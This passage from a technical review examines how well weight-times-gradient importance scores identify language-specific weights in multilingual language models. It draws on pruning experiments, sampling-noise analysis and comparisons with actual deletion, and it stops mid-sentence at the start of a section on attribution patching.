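Research on conflicting gradients uses a closely related condition. In *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treat each language as a separate objective and look for points where some weighted average of the language gradients is zero. Some such average must be zero at any point where no language can improve without another getting worse. In ordinary training, the weights are the languages' shares of the text. With only two languages, if their gradients are nonzero at such a point, they have exactly opposite directions and a cosine similarity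 of −1.

Hoang and colleagues measured the similarities while training two 8-billion-weight models further on eight languages. In Llama-3-8B, the similarity between pairs of languages varied widely and often fell below zero. In Qwen3-8B, it was mostly positive, with occasional sharp conflicts. Conflicts were often concentrated in particular layers. A positive similarity means that a small training step for one language also lowers the loss on the other, so Qwen3-8B was usually far from the exact compromise in the derivation.

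### What loosens the result

With additional languages, the rankings can differ. Each weight's gradients still have to satisfy one equation, but with K languages, K − 1 of them can vary freely. With shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, one weight could have gradients of 0, 0.5 and −0.5, and another 0.1, −0.8 and 0. The first weight would then score zero only on the main language, and the second only on the third language.

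Even then, no weight can have a nonzero average gradient on just one language, because the gradients on the other languages must cancel it. But if the language is rare, the gradient that cancels it can be tiny. In LLaMA-2, an average gradient of 1 on Russian text would require an average of only −0.0013 on the rest of the training text. Such a weight would look specific to Russian in almost any comparison of scores, even if deleting it did equal damage to every language.

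Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also breaks the exact proportion. In its simplest form, it adds λw to each weight's gradient, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The signed products, multiplied by their shares, then add up to −λw² instead of zero, which affects the balance most for large weights. Unfinished training has a similar effect because the total gradient is still nonzero and differs from weight to weight.

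The proportion also fails if the text used for scoring differs from the training text. Ma, Fang and Wang (2023), in *LLM-Pruner*, consider this an advantage. They score weights on other text, where the first-order term does not vanish, and so avoid computing second derivatives. But their scores then partly measure the mismatch between the two bodies of text. In a language study, both the Russian language and the difference between Russian web pages and Russian novels could affect the ranking.

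Taking the absolute value for each example avoids the cancellation, because the condition constrains only the averages. Suppose a weight's products are +10 on half the English sentences, −10 on the other half, and 0 on every Russian sentence. Both averages are zero, as the condition requires, so the absolute-mean score is 0 for both languages, but the mean-absolute score is 10 for English and 0 for Russian. Large batches make this difference harder to detect, because they bring the mean-absolute score closer to the absolute-mean score.

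### Scores summed during further training

Everything so far assumes that the model stays fixed while the researcher runs text through it. Zhang and colleagues instead train the model further on each language and add up |gw| over the course of that training. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* does nearly the same, but multiplies the weight's original size by the sum of its absolute gradients:

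$$\text{Zhang and colleagues: } \sum_t |g_t w_t| \qquad\qquad \text{the brain study: } |w|\sum_t |g_t|.$$

Here t counts training steps. Both sums take the absolute value at every step, so they avoid exact cancellation between languages. But each gradient comes from a slightly different model.

Under plain gradient descent, a weight moves by the learning rate times its gradient at each step. The sum of its absolute gradients is therefore the total distance it travels, divided by the learning rate. A weight scores highly if training on Russian moves it a lot, whether back and forth or steadily in one direction. The brain study similarly describes its score as high for large weights with "significant and frequent updates".

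This score can be far from the effect of deletion. In the earlier example with one weight, the loss was ½(w − 1.9)², and the weight started at 2. Suppose gradient descent brings the weight to 1.9. With a learning rate of 0.1, its absolute gradients add up to 1, and multiplying by the original weight gives a score of 2. With a learning rate of 0.01, the score is 20. Deleting the weight from the original model raises the loss by 1.8 in either case.

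A shared learning rate would keep the scores within one experiment on the same scale, but the summed score would still be higher for weights that had to change for the model to learn the new text. The model's existing ability in Russian may depend on those weights, or they may have been poorly set for Russian. The brain study deletes the selected weights from the original model, which does not include the changes that contributed to the score.

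If training barely changes the gradients, the sum is close to a constant multiple of an ordinary mean-absolute score. But a small change in the weights can still change the gradients a lot. In the example, moving the weight by 5%, from 2 to 1.9, reduces the gradient from 0.1 to zero. Most models also train with the Adam optimiser, which rescales each weight's step using a running average of its squared gradients, so the sum of the gradients is no longer a simple measure of distance.

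Sanh, Wolf and Rush (2020), in *Movement Pruning*, use the changing model deliberately. They add up −gw with its sign during training on a task, and keep the weights with the highest totals. Under plain gradient descent with small steps and learning rate η,

$$-\sum_t g_t w_t \approx \frac{w_{\text{end}}^2 - w_{\text{start}}^2}{2\eta}.$$

The total is positive for a weight that has moved away from zero and negative for one that has moved toward it. Sanh and colleagues call it an accumulator of movement, which suits their aim of choosing weights for the new task. In a language study, researchers want to know what the weights did before the extra training, and the amount of movement is weaker evidence about that.

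### Scores for neurons, heads and matrices

A group score based on the square of the sum lets contributions cancel within the group. Averaging over text can also make contributions from different sentences cancel.

Suppose a neuron has two weights, each with a product of +3 on one sentence and −3 on another. The products sum to +6 on the first sentence and −6 on the second, so the neuron's absolute-mean score is 0 and its mean-absolute score is 6. If the two products instead have opposite signs on each sentence, both scores are 0, because the products cancel within each sentence before the absolute value is taken.

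Ma and colleagues score groups of weights that they have to remove together to keep the network's dimensions consistent. They describe four ways to combine the scores within a group: add them, multiply them, take the largest, or use only the score of the part that runs last. The rationale for the fourth option is that deleting that part erases everything the group computed.

Group size also affects the comparison, because a sum of squares grows with the number of weights if their typical score stays the same. An attention head in the smallest LLaMA has roughly 170 times as many weights as a neuron, so its score would be about 170 times as high even if its individual weights were no more important. Dividing by the number of weights corrects for size, but the result then estimates the importance of an average weight in the group instead of the effect of deleting the whole group.

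### Sampling noise

The average signed product over N independent examples has a standard error of σ/√N, and taking its absolute value turns this noise into an upward bias. If a weight's true average is zero and the noise is normally distributed, its expected absolute-mean score is about 0.8σ/√N. That is 0.25σ with ten examples and 0.025σ with a thousand.

Ranking makes the problem worse. Suppose every weight in a 6.7-billion-weight model had a true average of zero and the same σ. The top 1% would still contain 67 million weights, all selected by chance. If the noise in the Russian and Spanish samples were independent, only about 1% of one language's set would also be in the other's. Subtracting each set from the other would leave nearly all of both, giving the researcher two large sets of apparently language-specific weights.

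A simple check is to compare the top weights from two separate samples of Russian. If subtracting one set from the other removes many of these weights, the ranking is fairly stable. The number of weights that remain shows how much of a difference between languages could come from sampling alone.

The required sample can be large. McCandlish and colleagues define a gradient noise scale, which in its simple form is the total variance of the per-example gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient. At a batch size equal to this scale, the expected squared error in the batch gradient equals the squared length of the true gradient. Reducing the squared error to 1% of that value takes 100 times as many examples. They found that the noise scale grows as the loss falls, so a well-trained model needs more text for a reliable absolute-mean score. Sentences from the same book also resemble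 one another, so a thousand of them contain less information than a thousand independent examples.

Ma and colleagues calculate their scores from ten samples of 128 tokens each, or 1,280 in total. This may be enough to find weights that are safe to prune, but it is weak evidence for claims about a whole language. Zhang and colleagues used 100,000 samples per language and repeated the selection with 10,000. Because they were also training the model, the larger sample both reduced noise and lengthened the training.

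Grouping weights does not necessarily reduce the noise. *NIRVANA* (2025) warns that scores for neurons and heads can vary more than scores for single weights, which makes the choice of text more important. It therefore prunes the model separately with several random batches and keeps the batch whose pruned model has outputs closest to the original's. It found no consistent relation between pruning results and the quality, diversity or quantity of the text.

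### Making scores comparable between languages

Even accurate scores can differ in scale between languages for reasons unrelated to specialisation. Tokens that a model predicts badly tend to produce larger gradients. LLaMA-2's average loss is 1.60 nats per token on Zhang and colleagues' Korean text and 2.84 on their Spanish text, so Spanish scores could be higher across the whole model.

Token counts affect the score if the loss is summed over tokens instead of averaged. Zhang and colleagues write their loss as a sum, and their test texts range from 630 tokens of Swahili to 7.6 million of Portuguese. If average gradients were equal, scores from samples of those sizes would be about 12,000 times higher for Portuguese. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects the scale, but the Swahili scores would still be much noisier. Scores that accumulate during training also grow with the number of steps.

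Multiplying all of one language's scores by a constant doesn't change its ranking or its top 1%, but it does affect any method that adds scores across languages or compares their sizes. The brain study defines its shared "core" by adding each weight's raw scores for Chinese, English and French, so the language with the largest scores has the most influence on which weights count as shared.

Dividing each score by the total for its language puts the languages on a common scale. Normalising within each layer or module, as Michel and colleagues and *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* do, also changes how weights in different parts of the model rank against each other. Neither method can recover information lost to cancellation. In the 90/10 example, dividing by the totals removes the factor of nine, so every weight has the same score for English and Russian.

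For its language-specific sets, the brain study uses percentile ranks, which do not depend on scale. It takes a weight's percentile for the target language and subtracts the higher of its percentiles for the other two. A weight at the 60th percentile for French and the 5th for both English and Chinese gets a difference of 55 points, while one at the 99th percentile for French and the 50th for the others gets 49. The method ranks the first weight as more specific to French, even though its score for French is only slightly above the median.

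## Pruning and ranking weights with the score

Most of the evidence on how well the first-order score ranks the parts of a network comes from pruning experiments, which mostly delete the lowest-scoring parts. A search for language-specific weights instead uses the highest-scoring parts.

### The pruning algorithm

Molchanov and colleagues set out the standard procedure in 2019. It starts from a trained network and repeats four steps:

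1. Run the network on small batches of training examples. On each batch, compute a score for every unit and update the weights with a small learning rate.
2. After a fixed number of batches, average each unit's scores.
3. Delete the units with the lowest averages.
4. Return to step 1, and stop once the network has reached the target size or the loss has passed a limit.

In their experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they deleted 100 units after every 30 batches of 256 images. Training between deletions lets the remaining weights compensate for the missing ones. Rescoring matters because a unit's contribution changes as others are removed. If two units serve the same function, deleting either one may have little effect, but the other then becomes essential.

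To test whether the loop helped, they deleted 10,000 units in a single step from ResNet-101, an image network with 101 layers, and then retrained it. The network misclassified 25.3% of images, compared with 24.62% for a network of similar size pruned gradually. In a smaller network that they did not retrain, scores computed once at the start also did clearly worse than scores recomputed after each round.

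### How well the score ranked units in image networks

To check the ranking directly, Molchanov and colleagues set each filter (a group of weights that produces one feature map) to zero in turn and measured the change in loss on a few thousand images. They computed the Spearman correlation between the scores and the squared changes in loss. This correlation compares only the order of two lists and equals 1 when the orders match. Their best version of the score used a gate after each normalisation layer.

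| Network | First-order score, all layers | First-order score, within a layer | Weight magnitude, all layers | Weight magnitude, within a layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.965 | 0.870 | 0.587 | 0.651 |
| VGG11-BN | 0.999 | 0.974 | 0.812 | 0.603 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.932 | 0.849 | 0.300 | 0.737 |

Later work usually quotes the all-layer figures, which are all above 0.93. These figures include differences between layers, which can be large and easy to rank. The averages within a layer are lower for all three networks but still well above those for weight magnitude.

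These results are strong evidence that the score can rank filters, but weaker evidence about single weights. When the same researchers summed the squared scores of a filter's individual weights instead of using a gate, the correlation within a layer fell to 0.740, 0.627 and 0.836. For VGG11-BN, that is barely better than magnitude. Rank correlation also doesn't measure whether the estimates are the right size, because it would still be perfect if every estimate were a tenth of the true value.

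The correlation depended heavily on the position of the gate. In ResNet-18, a smaller network trained on the CIFAR-10 image set, the correlation for the first convolutional layer of each block was 0.955 with the gate after batch normalisation and 0.275 with the gate before it. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's outputs to a standard spread, so it cancels small changes in a unit's scale but not its deletion. Adding the second-order term raised the lower correlation only to 0.376.

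Optimal Brain Damage pruned ResNet-18 badly even though its estimates reached a correlation of 0.901 across all layers. The correlation used squared estimates, but the pruning used signed ones, so it began with the units whose removal seemed to lower the loss. In deep networks, removing those units caused instability.

Pruning by the first-order score worked well when the gate was in the right place. Molchanov and colleagues removed 30% of the weights in ResNet-101, which cut the arithmetic by 40%, and the error rose only from 22.63% to 22.65%. Removing 60% of the weights raised the error to 24.62%. These errors were measured after 25 epochs of pruning and retraining, so they reflect both what the surviving weights did before pruning and what they could learn to do afterward.

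### Why a global ranking can empty a layer

Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, identified a bias in rankings that cover the whole network. It follows from the rescaling property of ReLU neurons: multiplying the incoming weights and the bias by any positive c, and dividing the outgoing weights by c, leaves the loss unchanged. The derivative of the loss with respect to c is therefore zero, and at c = 1 the chain rule gives

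$$\sum_{\text{in}} g_i w_i = \sum_{\text{out}} g_j w_j.$$

The signed products of weight and gradient therefore have the same total over a hidden neuron's incoming weights as over its outgoing weights. In a plain feed-forward network without biases, summing over neurons shows that all layers have the same total. The average score in a layer is then inversely proportional to its number of weights.

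Suppose one layer has 1,000 weights and another has 1,000,000. The average product in the large layer is a thousandth of that in the small one. If the scores within each layer are fairly even, deleting the million lowest-scoring weights removes the whole large layer and none of the small one. No information can then pass through the network, and retraining cannot fix this. Tanaka and colleagues call this layer-collapse.

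The law covers signed products, and their absolute values need not add up in the same way. But when Tanaka and colleagues scored VGG-19, an image network, before training, the absolute scores used by SNIP showed the same relation to layer size. Repeated scoring counteracts the bias because, as a large layer shrinks, its fixed total is shared among fewer weights and the average rises. They proved that repeated scoring avoids layer-collapse if all the products are positive.

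Part of the law holds in LLaMA. Each of its feed-forward neurons multiplies the output of a nonlinear function by a second number that depends linearly on the input. Doubling the weights that produce the second number and halving the neuron's outgoing weights leaves the model's output unchanged, so the signed products in those two groups of weights add up to the same total. But each transformer layer adds its result to its input, so the totals for different layers need not match. The law therefore doesn't predict which layers of a language model will score low.

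### Global and local cutoffs

A researcher can prune by ranking all the weights together or by removing the same percentage from each matrix. A global ranking lets some layers lose more weights than others, and Tanaka and colleagues cite evidence that it usually works far better. Pruning the same percentage from each matrix prevents layer-collapse, the removal of every weight in a layer, but it also removes weights from matrices that need all of them.

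In *TriSP*, Kara laouar, Bouyahiaoui and Boutorh (2026) prune language models by standardizing the scores within each layer before applying one threshold to the whole model. They note that deeper layers have different activation sizes and gradients from shallow ones, so a single threshold on raw scores would cut too much from low-scoring layers. To correct for this, they subtract each layer's average score and divide by the layer's standard deviation. They also account for the fact that an attention head contains far more weights than a neuron.

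Some methods use even smaller groups. Wanda, a widely used method for pruning language models, ranks each weight only against others in the same row of its matrix and removes the same percentage from every row. *TRIM* (2025) objects that rows differ in how much pruning they can tolerate, which matters most when a method removes a large share of the weights.

Applying the cutoff to the whole model or to each matrix can also affect where a researcher finds language-specific weights. The top 1% of weights in the whole model may lie mostly in a few matrices, while taking the top 1% of each matrix selects the same share from every matrix. The layers with the highest average scores may also not contain the highest individual scores. Datta and colleagues found that early and middle layers usually had higher average scores, but the few thousand most extreme weights were mostly in the last layers,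 whatever the task.

The share of weights removed from each layer may matter more than which weights are removed. Cheng and colleagues describe studies of pruning before training that suggest this, including one that set a percentage for each layer in advance and then deleted weights at random. If random deletion works well with the right percentages, a good pruning result is weak evidence for the individual scores.

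### Pruning heads and neurons in language models

Attention heads were early targets for pruning because a transformer has few enough of them to delete one by one. Michel and colleagues showed that many heads could be removed at test time with little effect. In *Damage-Aware Bandit Pruning for Vision and Language Transformers*, Ameen and Vadera (2026) compared ways of choosing which heads to remove from seven small language models. They deleted about 10% of the heads without retraining and measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles.

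To get their first-order score for a head, they multiplied each weight by its gradient, summed the products, and took the absolute value. They compared this with a Wanda-type score, which multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input and needs no gradient. They also tested actual deletions, using a search that used more of its limited trials on heads that looked safe to remove. The table gives the percentage change in perplexity, with the better of two search variants in the last column.

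| Model | Random | Magnitude | Wanda-type | First-order | Trial deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 158.9 | 862.0 | 33.9 | 13.4 | 1.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 13.7 | 95.0 | 120.6 | 8.4 | 0.9 |
| OPT-125M | 21.4 | 7.5 | 10.1 | 6.1 | 0.1 |
| OPT-350M | 11.5 | 58.0 | 36.8 | 12.6 | −1.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 259.0 | 106.4 | 1,080.8 | 23.3 | 7.8 |
| Pythia-410M | 538.3 | 889.7 | 2,932.5 | 209.5 | 16.5 |
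| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 66.1 | 35.4 | 21,298.4 | 302.3 | 6.8 |

The first-order score beat the Wanda-type score on every model but did worse than random selection on two of them. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, removing the heads that the first-order score ranked as least important did more than four times as much damage to perplexity as removing randomly selected heads. Trial deletions did best on every model, partly because they measure each head's effect after the earlier deletions, which scores computed once cannot take into account.

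For feed-forward neurons, the order reversed, and the Wanda-type score did better than the first-order score. When Ameen and Vadera deleted 5% of GPT-2's neurons in groups of 32, perplexity rose by 5.6% with the Wanda-type score, 7.6% with the first-order score and 11.9% with random groups. Selecting the groups by trial deletion lowered perplexity by 4.9%.

LLM-Pruner, the method of Ma and colleagues, applies the first-order score to larger models. *MoreauPruner* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares it with other methods on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA. Removing 20% of the weights without retraining raised perplexity on WikiText-2 from 12.62 to 19.09 with LLM-Pruner, 22.12 with Wanda, 27.51 with random pruning and 582.41 with magnitude pruning. In nats, the loss increased by 0.41, 0.56, 0.78 and 3.83 respectively, so the increase with the first-order score was roughly half that with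 random pruning. Brief retraining narrowed the gap between LLM-Pruner and Wanda, bringing their perplexities to 17.62 and 18.43.

The same paper tests whether the choice of weights is stable. Developers usually train a language model in one 16-bit number format, bfloat16, and run it in another, float16. Converting between them changes the weights only slightly, but the abstract reports "drastically different outcomes" when researchers prune the two versions. The measured differences are more modest. On WikiText-2, the perplexities of the two pruned models never differed by more than 0.8. On a second dataset, the largest gap was between 202.86 and 210.12, or under 4%, in models that pruning had already badly damaged.

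Similar perplexities don't show that the two pruned versions lost the same weights, since removing different weights can harm a model equally. This hardly matters for pruning, but a researcher who wants to identify the weights the model uses for Russian needs the selected sets to match, and perplexity doesn't measure that.

Pruning can also work with noisy scores. Wang, Zhang and colleagues increased the text for one version of their method from ten samples to 1,000. Before retraining, average accuracy on seven sets of questions rose from 57.30% to 58.12%, and perplexity on WikiText-2 fell from 18.72 to 18.50. These gains are small, even though a hundred times as much text would greatly reduce the sampling noise in each weight's score.

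### First-order scores and Wanda

Wanda's score measures how much a weight can contribute to the output of its own matrix, regardless of whether the rest of the model uses that output. The first-order score estimates the weight's effect on the loss, but it relies on a gradient that may be noisy or close to zero.

*Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026) reports that Wanda's score and the size of the gradient were only weakly correlated, with a Spearman correlation of 0.086 across two million weights in small trainable matrices added to Qwen2.5-3B. The full first-order score would probably agree with Wanda's more closely, because both include the size of the weight.

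Recent methods combine the two scores. Kara laouar and colleagues report that GBLM-Pruner, which adds a gradient term to Wanda's score, consistently beat plain Wanda on LLaMA-2 when each removed half the weights. *Wanda++* (2025) also adds gradients, but computes them within one transformer layer at a time to save memory. Kara laouar and colleagues take the square root of the product of a Wanda-type score and a gradient-based score. With retraining, this gave lower perplexity than LLM-Pruner in all their tests. Across these results and those for heads and neurons, neither score is better in general.

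### The text used for scoring

Data-dependent scores depend on the text the researcher runs through the model, which pruning researchers call calibration text. Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Language-targeted Pruning*, pruned the same models with calibration text in seven languages. They used Wanda and SparseGPT, which relies on second-order information about each layer. Their results therefore concern data-dependent scores in general, not the first-order score specifically. For each language, they used 512 passages of 1,024 tokens and deleted half the weights.

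These are the perplexities for an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model pruned with Wanda:

| Calibration text | Arabic | English | Russian | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unpruned model) | 13.7 | 10.2 | 9.2 | 11.6 |
| Arabic | 30.1 | 18.6 | 16.6 | 37.9 |
| English | 44.5 | 16.5 | 18.3 | 42.1 |
| Russian | 34.6 | 17.5 | 15.0 | 39.7 |
| Swahili | 39.0 | 18.8 | 18.2 | 28.7 |

The pruned model's loss on each language was lowest when the calibration text was in that language. But pruning raised the loss on every language, whichever calibration text was used. On Arabic, the loss was 0.79 nats above the unpruned model's with Arabic calibration text, and another 0.39 nats higher with English text.

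Accuracy on questions followed the calibration language much less closely. Calibrating on the language of the questions gave the best result in 58.3% of cases for the Llama 3 model and 45.8% for Aya 23, a model built for multilingual use. Many of the differences were within the margin of error. On a Spanish reading test, Llama 3 pruned with Wanda scored 57.3% after German calibration and 55.1% after Spanish. Kurz and colleagues suggest that calibrating in a language protects features specific to that language but not the shared features needed for knowledge and reasoning.

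SparseGPT deleted almost the same weights for German, English and Chinese in three of the four attention matrices in the first layer, with an overlap above 95%. The overlap was lower in the attention output matrices, but there even different samples of the same language led to different deletions, especially after the 20th layer. Differences between languages in those matrices may therefore partly reflect sampling.

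Other abilities can depend on the calibration text far more than languages do. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026), a model pruned with ordinary web text kept 60.7% of its general ability but only 0.4% of its ability to write code. Earlier comparisons found that the choice of text made little difference, which the paper attributes to averaging over general tests. *Think Before You Prune* (2025) found that calibrating on mathematical reasoning preserved mathematical ability better than calibrating on ordinary training text, but that the benefit did not extend to other subjects.

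The code result shows that weights with low scores on web text can be essential for code. This is some evidence for selective weights, but it doesn't identify them, because the pruned half of the model contains billions of weights and the code ability may have depended on only a small fraction of them.

### What pruning does not test

Pruning works if low-scoring weights are harmless to remove, even if most high-scoring weights are useless too. Locating language-specific weights works only if the high-scoring weights matter. Suppose only ten of a network's 100 weights affect the loss. If a score places all ten somewhere in the top half, a researcher can delete the bottom 50 without changing the loss. But 40 of the top 50 weights still do nothing, and the top five may not include any that matter.

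Keeping a useless weight during pruning wastes a little memory, but a researcher who counts the same weight as part of a "Russian region" makes a false claim about the model. *FAIR-Pruner* (2025) notes earlier findings that removing units with small first-order scores can still raise the loss noticeably, particularly in deeper layers, so a low score does not guarantee that a unit is safe to prune.

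Li and Bhaskara (2025), in *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning*, select the highest-scoring neurons for further training instead of deleting the lowest-scoring ones. For image classifiers, they compute a separate score for each class, since a neuron that detects whiskers might matter for cats and little else. Ranking neurons by their highest score on any class lowered overall accuracy, because one class could make a neuron seem more important than it was. Their experiments test which neurons are useful to train, not what each neuron already does.

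Molchanov and colleagues' correlations cover both the high and low ends of the ranking, but only for filters in image networks. The most direct evidence for single weights in language models comes from Datta and colleagues' masking experiments. Zeroing about 1,500 of the most extreme-scoring weights in a 3-billion-weight LLaMA model, or one in two million, reduced its performance to near zero on most of their tests. Zeroing a similar number of weights chosen by size alone or gradient alone did much less harm.

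So a weight with a very high score can be important. But deleting the weights with the most negative values of −gw did damage too, as did deleting those with the most positive values, although the first-order estimate wrongly predicted that deleting the negative ones would lower the loss. The damage also extended across programming, mathematics and common-sense questions, as one would expect if the weights were general rather than specific to one category.

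## Where the linear estimate departs from actual deletion

The argument's first premise is that a weight's first-order score approximates the effect of deleting it. The estimate uses the slope at the weight's trained value for the whole distance to zero, so it goes wrong when the slope changes along the way. In a transformer, the slope changes because of curvature in the loss, flat stretches in softmax and activation functions, and normalisation.

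### Curvature and the size of the deleted part

How much the second-order term ½hw² matters depends on how much of the network the experimenter deletes. When a model's predicted probabilities are accurate, curvature equals Fisher information. If s is the signed product of weight and gradient on a single token, the two terms then have sizes of roughly

$$\text{first-order: } \big|\mathbb{E}[s]\big| \qquad\qquad \text{second-order: } \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[s^2].$$

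For a weight with products of around ±0.0001 nats, the second-order term is about 5 × 10⁻⁹ nats. In a sample of 100,000 independent tokens, the noise in the average of s is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ nats, some sixty times larger, so sampling is the bigger source of error. A head can have gate derivatives of around ±1 nat, which makes its second-order term about 0.5 nats, too large to ignore.

The linear estimate should therefore work better for ordinary single weights than for heads, matrices or layers. In the same formula, doubling the products doubles the first-order term but quadruples the second-order term, so the estimate is least reliable for the highest-scoring weights, which are the ones a search for language-specific weights selects.

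For a whole layer, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, write the deletion effect as

$$-g^{\top}\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta^{\top}H\,\theta + R,$$

where θ is the list of the layer's weights, g their gradient, H the table of second derivatives and R the rest. They expect the curvature term to dominate when the weights are large and lie in directions of high curvature. They add that R is not negligible either, because deleting a layer is such a large change.

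### Flat stretches in softmax and activation functions

Attention heads use softmax to turn scores into positive weights that add up to one. When one score is far above the others, its position gets nearly all the attention, and small changes in the scores hardly alter the weights. The gradient with respect to the scores is then close to zero, even if the model depends on which position the head attends to.

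A head that chooses between two positions shows how large the error can be. Let a weight w = 10 multiply an input of 1 to give the difference between the two attention scores. The preferred position gets

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10}} = 0.99995$$

of the attention. The slope of p at that point is 0.000045, so the linear estimate is that deleting w lowers p by 0.00045. Deletion actually makes the two scores equal and lowers p to 0.5. The estimate is too small by a factor of about 1,100.

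This error can reverse a comparison between languages. Suppose the input to the same weight is 1 on English text and 0.2 on Russian text, so that the score difference is 10 in English and 2 in Russian. Deleting the weight lowers p by 0.50 in English and 0.38 in Russian, but the linear estimates are 0.00045 and 0.21. If the loss depends on p in the same way in both languages, the weight's sensitivity score is more than 460 times higher on Russian, although deleting it harms English more. The English score is low because p is so close to 1 there that a small change in the weight barely affects it.

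Activation functions have flat stretches too. A ReLU neuron that receives 2 through one weight and −3 through another has a total input of −1, so its output and gradient are both 0. Both weights therefore score zero, even though deleting the second would raise the neuron's output from 0 to 2.

AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) compared linear estimates for activations with exact measurements in Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion weights, and found the softmax error there. Many of the parts that the estimate wrongly ranked low were queries and keys, the lists of numbers that a head multiplies together to get its attention scores. In many of these cases, replacing the query or key greatly changed the attention.

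The linear estimate can also be too low when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. For example, if the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the true total is 0.10. If the estimate overstates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, making it −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

### Normalisation and a score of exactly zero

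Many networks rescale a list of numbers to a standard size before using it. If a group of weights affects the output only through such a step, multiplying all of them by the same positive number c changes nothing. Write L(c) for the loss after that multiplication. L(c) is constant for all positive c, so its derivative is zero, and at c = 1 the chain rule gives

$$\left.\frac{dL}{dc}\right|_{c=1} = \sum_i g_i w_i = 0.$$

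The group's signed products add up to exactly zero. This is true for each token separately, so using more text or averaging in a different order doesn't change the sum. The sum is zero no matter how harmful deleting the group would be, because deletion sets c to 0, where the argument no longer applies.

The query matrix of an attention head is an example in models that normalise their queries, such as the Qwen3 family. The head multiplies the current token's list x by its query matrix W to get a query, rescales the query to a standard length, and compares it with the key at each visible position:

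$$q = Wx, \qquad \hat{q} = \frac{q}{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}(q^2) + \epsilon}}, \qquad \text{score}_j \propto \hat{q} \cdot k_j.$$

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If we ignore ε, doubling W doubles q but leaves the normalised query unchanged. The attention, output and loss therefore stay the same, so the summed score of W is zero.

Deleting W makes q zero, which makes every attention score zero. Softmax then gives equal weight to every visible position. A head that took nearly all its information from one of 400 positions now gives that position 1/400 of its attention and mixes in the other 399. If the model needs the head to find a name earlier in the text, deletion destroys that ability, but the group score does not reflect this loss.

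The individual weights of W generally have nonzero scores, since deleting one weight changes the direction of the query as well as its length. Adding the absolute values or squares of these scores therefore gives a positive group score, but that total does not estimate the effect of deleting the whole matrix.

LLaMA does not normalise its queries, but it does normalise each token's list before the final prediction, so the gate derivative for the whole final list is also zero. Yet deleting that list makes all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary equally likely, a loss of 10.4 nats. A part that supplies most of the final list has a direct gate derivative near zero, because enlarging it mostly enlarges the list without changing its direction. Batch normalisation caused a similar failure in Molchanov and colleagues' image networks when they placed the gate before it.

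### Measurements on transformers

Experiments that compare gradients with actual deletions can show how often these errors matter in practice. Abbes and colleagues compared three quantities for each layer of a model: the size of the gradient (which they call a tangent), the size of the change that further training makes (a chord), and the rise in loss when the model skips the layer (a finite jump). They show that the three agree only under conditions that large models do not meet.

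The change from training was measured with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices called adapters. In the transformers tested, the gradient had an average Spearman correlation of +0.47 with the damage from skipping a layer and −0.66 with the size of the adapter change. The adapter change and the damage were negatively correlated in every transformer with up to 14 billion weights. Skipping early layers did the most harm, while training changed the late layers most. Ordinary training of all the weights also gave a negative correlation, so the adapters did not cause the result. In the two largest transformers, with 32 and 70 billion weights, the correlation was close to zero.

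These results give another reason to doubt scores summed during further training, because the layers that training changes most may not be the ones the original model depends on. The evidence is indirect, since it concerns the size of the total change in whole layers, not sums of |gw| for single weights.

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, made a similar comparison within small transformers trained from scratch to reverse or sort sequences of three to seven numbers. Each model had four layers, each with four attention heads and a feed-forward block, for a total of 20 parts. Ye then deleted each part in turn and measured how much accuracy fell on sequences of eight to eleven.

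| Task | Correlation with damage from zeroing the output | Correlation with damage from using the average output |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Sorting | 0.34 | 0.27 |

Across the ten sorting models, the correlation in the last column ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. The gradient tended to rank heads in the second layer too high and heads in the last layer too low. Gradients were more than three times as large in the second layer.

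Ye's measure is the norm of the gradient divided by the square root of the number of weights. It leaves out the weights' values, so the experiment does not test weight times gradient, and neither does the +0.47 correlation from Abbes and colleagues. Including the weights might improve the rankings or worsen them. Ye also measured damage as lost accuracy on longer sequences, whereas a first-order score estimates a change in loss. The results are a good reason to distrust bare gradients, but they are weaker evidence about the first-order score.

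Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, using a test that does multiply by the gradient. They estimate how much each token in a model's written reasoning contributes to its answer by multiplying the token's list at one layer by the gradient of the answer's log-probability. This gives the derivative of the log-probability with respect to a gate that scales the list. To check the estimate, they scaled the list down at that layer alone and measured the drop in log-probability. In a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, the median drop stayed within about 10% of the linear prediction.

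The check covered only eight pieces of reasoning about school mathematics, and in each it kept only the quarter of cases with the largest measured drop. This excluded any case with a high estimate and almost no real effect, and a median does not show large errors in either direction. When Zhao and colleagues compared rankings instead, 72% of the tokens in the estimated top 30% were also in the exact top 30%, against 30% by chance. For the top half, the agreement was 81%, against 50% by chance. The estimate was clearly informative, but more than a quarter of the tokens it placed in the top 30% did not belong there.

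None of these experiments deleted individual weights. The calculation with E[s²] suggests that the estimate should do better there, except for the extreme weights.

### Attribution patching

Research on how models compute their answers has produced the most detailed tests of the linear estimate. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on one prompt, replaces the activation of one component with its value on a slightly different prompt, and measures the change in the output. Attribution patching estimates that change as

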